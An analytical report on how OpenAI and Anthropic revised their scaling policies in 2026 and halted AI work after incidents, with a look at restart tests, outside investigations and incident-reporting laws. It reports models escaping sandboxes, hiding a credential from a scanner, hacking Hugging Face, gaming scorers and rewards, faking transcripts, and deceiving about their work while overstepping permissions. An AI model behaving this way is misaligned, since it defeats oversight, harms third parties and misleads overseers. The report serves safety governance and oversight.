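Anthropic made the largest amendment on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped its general pledge to pause. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

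The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses while the others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

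A duty to delay remains in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
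| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |

Neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a reckless competitor, because it has no lead and not every competitor is careful. The first policy would have required a pause in that situation unless the competitor was dangerous enough to justify using the emergency clause. Anthropic may now also continue when it is unsure about other companies, because each duty requires good evidence about them, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

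Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He argued that the company could always revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that it was binding itself. The text does allow revision, but a public promise to pause can still have force, because withdrawing it is embarrassing and employees may object. The stronger criticism is that Version 3 lets other companies' models count in favour of going ahead, which is close to the reasoning that Anthropic rejected in a 2023 footnote. The July version also contains nothing like the earlier promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause.

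The change may have effects outside Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on frameworks of this kind. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would become a "floor" for regulation if there was enough political will to reduce AI risk. He adds that a practice can influence the law without being an ironclad commitment. Still, if legislators copy a conditional promise, the floor will be weaker than if they had copied an unconditional one.

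Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. An April amendment stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the policy now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no duty applies. Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems right, because being free to pause does not oblige the company to do so. A more substantial April amendment let the Trust request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, and gave the Trust a veto over the choice of reviewer.

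The policy also has a special procedure for decisions that rely on competitors' behaviour. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with competitors' and describe the company's efforts to encourage regulation. The trustees can therefore refuse approval, which they cannot do for ordinary releases. But their approval applies to the report, and the policy does not specify what happens to a model already in use if they refuse.

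### The clauses as derogations

The conditions international law sets for a derogation, and the time limits and court review found in domestic law, are a useful test here, but only as a drafting standard. These policies are voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI both address California's framework law in separate documents, so using one of these clauses would probably not break that law by itself. The table omits the fast-track, which relaxes no safety rule, and Anthropic's general warning about rivals.

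| Condition | Anthropic, 2023: extreme emergency | Anthropic, 2025: interim measures | OpenAI, 2025: rival without safeguards | Anthropic, July 2026: marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave threat | Yes: imminent global catastrophe | No: required safeguards not ready | Partly: a rival's dangerous system, but no imminent harm | Partly: high risk across the industry, but no imminent harm |
| Necessity | Partly: AI must help the defence | Partly: full safeguards not possible at once | No | Partly: must discuss any benefits of continuing |
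| Proportion | No limit | Yes: equal assurance | Yes: little added risk, and safer than the rival | Partly: must explain whether benefits justify the risks |
| Time limit | None | No date; lasts until full safeguards are ready | None | None, but a new report every three to six months |
| Notice | Public, as far as possible | Board and Trust | Public | Public, with redactions |
| Outside review | Government consulted first; none afterwards | None required by the clause | None required | Trust approves; outside reviewer in some cases |

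None of the four has a fixed end date, which is the most obvious defect and the easiest to correct. Anthropic's regular reports come closest to having one.

Anthropic's 2023 clause set a very demanding trigger but then allowed almost any loosening, while OpenAI's provision has an easier trigger but limits how far the company's safeguards may fall. A clause with Anthropic's trigger and OpenAI's limits would be considerably better than either, although a company might find it too narrow ever to use.

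The requirements in the necessity row are all weak. OpenAI, for instance, only has to conclude that lowering its safeguards would cause little harm, not show that keeping them would cause any.

### Should a safer developer keep up with a reckless one?

The case for competitor clauses starts from the assumption that a reckless developer will build a dangerous system whatever anyone else does. If a careful developer pauses, it removes the risk from its own models but not from the rival's. It also loses revenue, staff, influence over legislation, and access to the advanced models that safety researchers need to study. The danger is then much the same, but fewer people are equipped to deal with it.

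This argument depends on three claims that a developer can't easily verify. The first is that its pause would not slow other developers. Developers copy each other's methods and respond to each other's releases, so a pause by a leading company could well slow the rest. The second is that it would use its position to improve safety. The third is that it is safer than its rival, and almost every company believes this about itself.

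Every developer can therefore make the same argument about the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless company creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five careful companies each lower their safeguards, adding an independent 1% risk apiece. Each could call its own addition small, but together they raise the total risk by nearly half, to about 14.4% (1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁵).

OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would if everyone measured safeguards accurately, because neither company could then cut its protections below the other's. Suppose two companies make this promise, both start at 80 on a 100-point scale of protection, and each underrates the other by 10 points. The first company sees its rival at 70 and drops to 71. The second sees the first at 61 and drops to 62. After each makes another cut, they are at 53 and 44, and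 both believe they have kept the promise. Sharing evidence would reduce such errors, though companies have commercial and security reasons not to show competitors how their safeguards work.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is a better answer in principle, because it gives competitors a reason to be careful too. However, it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one holdout releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. This follows from its view that no company can safely stop alone, a problem that no single company's policy can solve.

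OpenAI took a different approach to the race in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

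Under the Charter, OpenAI should stop competing with a rival that is careful and close to success, but under the 2025 framework it may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. OpenAI has a commercial reason to see a rival as careless, and neither document gives anyone outside the company the final decision.

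## What happened when developers halted work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work on their own models several times in 2026, even though their policies treat competition as a reason to keep going. The companies made these decisions themselves, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a government order. Some halts were emergency stops after a model did something its developer had tried to prevent. Others followed failed safety gates or were planned delays, but the companies tend to describe them all as pausing or pacing.

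### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The first of these pauses became public on 20 July, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It concerned a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to it and monitored what it did.

In one test, staff asked the model to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential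 into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the credential, openly explaining that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the remaining failures to be minor, though one was a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process the model had permission to end. OpenAI then restored limited access.

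The pause could not undo the GitHub post. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The leak did little damage because the model had published only a training technique, but pausing a model would not recall stolen data or working attack code either.

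### Hugging Face and the August pauses

OpenAI did not notice when its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of its own role to 20 July, a week after the attack ended and the same day it published its account of the long-horizon model.

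OpenAI then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

In a longer pause, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on 18 August without giving the dates. The company said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It is therefore hard to tell whether either reason alone would have led to the pause.

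Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The run went ahead on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In August OpenAI described the run as "planned" and on hold, but in September it wrote that it had restarted a run it had "previously paused", so it is unclear whether the company interrupted the run or postponed its start.

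The partial pause in Astra work was closer to a failed gate, because it followed from an assessment of what the model could do. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a broad stop also halts the research that might make it safe to resume.

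### The September pause

The next pause followed the DNS breach of 20 September, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, long before staff shut the run down, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, OpenAI paused tool-enabled work on its most capable models, not just the run that had failed. This seems reasonable, since other runs might have had the same containment weakness.

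During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This assurance is limited because it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

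OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It gave its account of the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also give 1 October as the restart date, and both rely on OpenAI for it.

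One restriction, on live internet access during frontier training, remains in place. OpenAI imposed it before the September breach and will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The company has not explained what improvements would be enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

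Anthropic began reviewing records of past evaluations on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed an incident two days earlier. It went through 141,000 runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of three organisations. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

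The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. It also argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic partly conceded the point about warning signs, writing in its assessment that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe (Anthropic).

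Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two emergency stops. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation were running again, with monitoring that could block an escape attempt before the model carried it out. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring software.

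Anthropic had reason to suspect the training environments as well as the evaluations. To find out what flawed environments can do to a model, it trained one on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports pausing suspect environments instead of only improving the sandbox around them, although Anthropic ran it on its own models and simulated every action.

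Anthropic had already intervened in training twice that year. In February, it discarded three days of a training run after the model began to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it checked them and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, leaving flawed environments in use.

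### A cancelled release and a planned delay

On 28 September, eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

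OpenAI told the newspaper that this decision was separate from the training pause. On television, Sam Altman described it as "normal course", saying the model would not have been good for users. That description fits a response to a failed safety gate, which requires no emergency power.

Anthropic announced a planned delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay.

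Amodei also announced a 14-day wait, during which Anthropic will not use a newly trained frontier model for research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build its successor. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, though he said the period might grow. The same article reports that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones, but it gives no dates or reasons for either.

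### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Stated condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model (emergency stop) | Model evaded its sandbox and other controls | Not disclosed | Internal use of the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; over several weeks before 20 July | None published beforehand; access returned after tests of new safeguards |
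| OpenAI: research clusters (emergency stop) | Hugging Face attack | Not disclosed | Frontier-model jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Not disclosed | Dates not disclosed; varied by job | A finding that each job could safely resume |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (mainly an emergency stop) | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Not disclosed | Training of the latest models intended for release | Not disclosed | Two weeks; dates not disclosed | No specific test disclosed |
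| OpenAI: largest frontier run (stop or delay) | As above | Not disclosed | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August; start not disclosed | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: Astra (failed gate) | Possible Critical cyber capability | Not disclosed | Work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Announced 7 August; no single end date | Meeting the new security standard |
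| OpenAI: network breach (emergency stop) | Model reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI; no person named | Tool-enabled work on the most capable models | Not specified | 11 days, to 1 October | Stronger containment; no measurable standard given |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (failed gate) | Deception and exceeding its permissions in tests | OpenAI; no person named | Release | Plans to train new models from the same base | Permanent for this version | None |
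| Anthropic: cyber evaluations (emergency stop) | Unauthorised access by Claude during tests | Not disclosed | Outside and, briefly, internal evaluations of unreleased models | Not disclosed | Dates not disclosed; over by 31 August | No advance test disclosed; new monitoring and isolation in place |
| Anthropic: training environments (emergency stop) | As above | Not disclosed | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Not disclosed | Several weeks; some still off on 31 August | Better monitoring or human review for those still off |
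| Anthropic: next model (planned delay) | A decision to require a higher standard | Anthropic; no person named | Pre-training | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks, to January | Company satisfied with safety and security progress |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait (standing rule) | Completion of a new frontier model | Anthropic; no person named | Use of it to make later models more capable | Not specified | 14 days | None beyond the passage of time |

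OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write that "we" paused. OpenAI's posts of July, August and 1 September don't name anyone who ordered a stop, and Anthropic's August post doesn't either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee used its powers, or whether an engineer asked for any of these stops first.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute detected incidents independently, but the companies supplied the reasons for the stops, the details of what they covered, and most of the claims about fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and had not verified the repairs that OpenAI reported. Developers may also disclose incidents late. In September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, Google revealed that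 its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Some stops may never have been announced. The list also can't include occasions when staff wanted to stop and management refused, so it probably makes both companies look more willing to halt than they are.

### How quickly the stops came

Almost all of the delay in July was in detection. An instant off switch would not have helped, because OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone. Hugging Face knew about an intrusion earlier, but a victim can't ask the right developer to stop until someone works out whose model is responsible. Anthropic's April incident went undetected for longer, and the company found it only by searching old records.

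By September, OpenAI had a monitor on the run, and the main problem had shifted from detecting the breach to responding to it. According to Forkast, the shutdown came about 165 minutes after the breach and 150 minutes after the alert. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which is meant to shorten the time between alert and shutdown.

Response time fell from about a week in July to less than three hours in September, which suggests improvement, but the failures were different. In July, agents attacked another company from a test that OpenAI was not monitoring. In September, a model contacted a chatbot during a monitored training run. Another incident outside the monitored systems could still take days to find.

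### What the stops cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. The only useful figure it gave was for monitoring, which it estimated takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The company also said its September pause had hurt its ability to compete with other developers, according to Business Standard. That is plausible, though a company that wants credit for caution has a reason to emphasise what it gave up.

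Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a smaller loss for OpenAI than it sounds. The company gave up one product update, less than a month after releasing the previous model. It kept much of the underlying work and hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would equal about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. But the delay affects only pre-training, so Anthropic could continue to improve its existing models.

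One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to use its computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. Without Anthropic's original schedule, outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up.

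Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is some evidence against the worry that a stock market listing makes stopping too expensive. However, it is one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved the price. A planned six-week delay is also easier for investors to accept than an unexplained halt with no end date.

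The pauses also had some benefits. Amodei said the delay helped Anthropic move more people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He did not say how many were serious. One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers released corrected versions, so OpenAI's pause helped people who had never used its models.

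### Did the written frameworks drive the decisions?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly influenced how the company treated Astra, but it explains the other stops much less well. The framework's halting clause for Critical models did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. When OpenAI announced the August pause, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, its new monitoring rule called for pausing the activity that triggered an alert, but the company stopped tool-enabled work on all its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on deception and on exceeding its permissions, neither of which is among the three areas of dangerous capability that the framework tracks.

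Anthropic's stops are also hard to trace to its written policy. Its August post about the paused evaluations and training environments does not cite the Responsible Scaling Policy as a reason. In explaining the November delay, Amodei referred to a higher standard that the company had recently decided to require. He did not mention a clear lead or careful competitors, the policy's two grounds for a required delay. The delay fits the policy's looser statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even when not required to.

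To their credit, both companies stopped more often than their frameworks required, but this makes the frameworks a poor guide to when they will stop next. The companies also wrote much of the detail in their rules after incidents, and rules written this way tend to fit the most recent failure best. OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after July and introduced Control Room after September, and Anthropic asked its testing partners to adopt stricter practices after its own incidents.

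Anthropic must make another such decision in January, when it will judge whether it has made enough progress on safety and security to begin pre-training. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied, but he has given no measure of what would satisfy it.

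## How does a stop end, and who reviews it?

The stop Anthropic decided on in January has a rough end date but no standard the work must meet before it resumes, and several other stops in 2026 began with neither. An end date alone would not be enough. If nobody makes a decision, a rule override should lapse, but a stop should continue until the work passes a test for resuming.

### Evidence instead of an expiry date

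Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halted run costs its developer $2 million a day and staff need 14 more days to find the fault, so waiting will cost $28 million. Restarting now might cause an incident that does $500 million of damage. Waiting is cheaper if the chance of that incident is above 5.6% (28 ÷ 500). But nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 20% until someone investigates, and a stop that expires on a set date can end before that happens. A resumption test requires the developer to find out before it restarts. The developer also shouldn't be the only one to weigh these costs, because it pays for the idle computers while other people may suffer most of the damage.

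A useful test would establish what caused the incident, whether the repair works against a model at least as capable as the one that misbehaved, and which other runs share the fault. The nearest published example is OpenAI's replay of its long-horizon model's misbehaviour in July. This is a sensible start because it uses real failures, but OpenAI replayed only "a small set" of cases, and a replay can't reveal a new way around the controls.

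The monitor that OpenAI added to that model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users therefore judge interruptions to their own work. That is tolerable for one employee's session, but it would be a poor rule for a training run, where a manager facing a deadline would decide.

A stop with no end date can do serious harm too. A company with a few months' cash may not survive a long one. Executives who favour a different project, or directors feuding with the chief executive, could keep a run stopped by never being satisfied with the evidence. Even honest reviewers have a reason to refuse a restart, since they would share the blame if it went badly but probably not for a delay.

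One option is to require approval from a higher body each time a stop is extended. Ackerman similarly proposes requiring rising majorities to renew emergency powers. The head of safety might be able to pause a run for a week, the chief executive for a month, and only the board for longer, with each giving written reasons. A faction that wanted to prolong a stop would then have to persuade people outside it.

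This seems to reintroduce an expiry date, because the hold would lapse if the board failed to meet. The developer can avoid the problem by separating the hold from permission to run. When the hold lapses, the emergency ends and the run returns to the ordinary safety gate, where it needs the same approval as a new run. The run doesn't restart automatically, but the people who ordered the stop lose their special control over the run. This works only if the ordinary gate is strict, because if a manager can normally start a run alone, a lapsed hold is almost the same as a restart.

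### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They propose a stricter gate for frontier reinforcement learning runs, with documentation that would ideally amount to a full safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines in the most detail.

For alignment training, the developer must show that it has reduced the risk of teaching the model to misbehave. AI agents and human reviewers look for flawed tasks that a model could cheat on, and staff adjust the systems that grade its attempts to penalise cheating. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels at which this blocks the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the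 model's chain of thought, its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors could no longer rely on it.

To contain a model, the developer must secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it. Staff test them by having saved copies of models from frontier runs try to break out. They also test every service the model could access during training, such as a store of saved web pages, because agents can misuse such services. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through Artifactory, which OpenAI had provided so that they could install software.

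The developer needs a monitoring system that misses very few known kinds of misbehaviour, even if it raises more false alarms. An urgent alert goes to someone on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges it in time. That rule would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

Once the safety case is written, a colleague looks for weaknesses in its argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the developer must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected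 training.

Giving each reviewer a veto suits a decision about resuming a run, because the run stays stopped if they disagree. But every named reviewer is a senior manager. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. The chief executive makes "all final decisions" under the Preparedness Framework, and it is unclear whether that includes overruling a veto.

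The dissent report depends on employees feeling free to disagree. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI dismissed the three around the start of October, and that they warned this could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the next employee who has to write a dissent report will probably remember the dismissals.

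Nobody has yet shown that a safety case for training can be rigorous. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the standards of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Training changes the system, so a case written before training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

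Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves that decision open. A list of good practices doesn't settle it either, and thezvi doubts that completing everything on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI later proposed shared rules that would require all developers to prove their safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability, but the proposal also leaves open the exact level and how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

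The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or public release. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that they slow its releases.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

A safety case is the developer's own argument, so its quality depends on how well the developer understands what went wrong last time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine part of its understanding. According to its technical report, it asked METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved, and hired advisers including CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings of its own inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report and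 the investigators' 91-page one both appeared on 26 August.

The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, use that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

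OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they might have published a wrong account of how the agents organised themselves.

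The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They then worked together to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If a developer had closed the message board but resumed work with the impossible tasks still in place, the agents would have lost their means of cooperating but still had a reason to cheat.

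The investigation could not establish whether OpenAI was ready to resume. Its scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs, the company's own inquiry, earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable". A small part of the activity was also missing from the data.

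Some of the evidence was also false. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. An agent could make it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI's September guidelines call for storing transcripts so that nobody can change them afterwards. This prevents later edits, but it would also preserve any entry the agent had already faked. An investigator therefore also needs records that the agent can't influence, such as logs from the computers it runs on.

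OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. To their credit, they also disclose that they worried a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for future access has a reason to soften criticism.

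A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for this. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted legislation to require this if companies refuse. The NTSB can compel companies to produce evidence. An aircraft manufacturer helps it establish the facts but doesn't edit its conclusions.

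METR has since asked for more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Assigning three people to each for six days would be a considerable burden, so a rule would have to define which incidents are serious enough to warrant such an inquiry.

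### Evaluators inside the companies

The METR and Redwood team arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. Evaluators already working inside the company could have seen the evidence sooner and might have questioned the missing monitor before the attack. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

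On 9 October, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, Financial Express reports. It is unclear whether either company had evaluators in place by December. In its November account of how a model advances between stages, OpenAI said two internal bodies, its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, may review or oversee these decisions.

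The evaluators' contracts will matter more than the pledges. An evaluator who sees a dangerous run but can't tell anyone outside the company adds little more than another employee would. The contracts should settle whether evaluators see live alerts, can ask for a pause and can publish without approval, and who can dismiss them. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also become less willing to criticise it, so they might need to rotate.

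### Duties to report incidents

Outsiders can also learn about a stop through reports required by law. The three sets of rules that apply to the largest developers differ more in their definitions than in their purposes.

| | California: Senate Bill 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
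| Reportable incident | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Much the same as California's, after amendments in 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches |
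| Reports go to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

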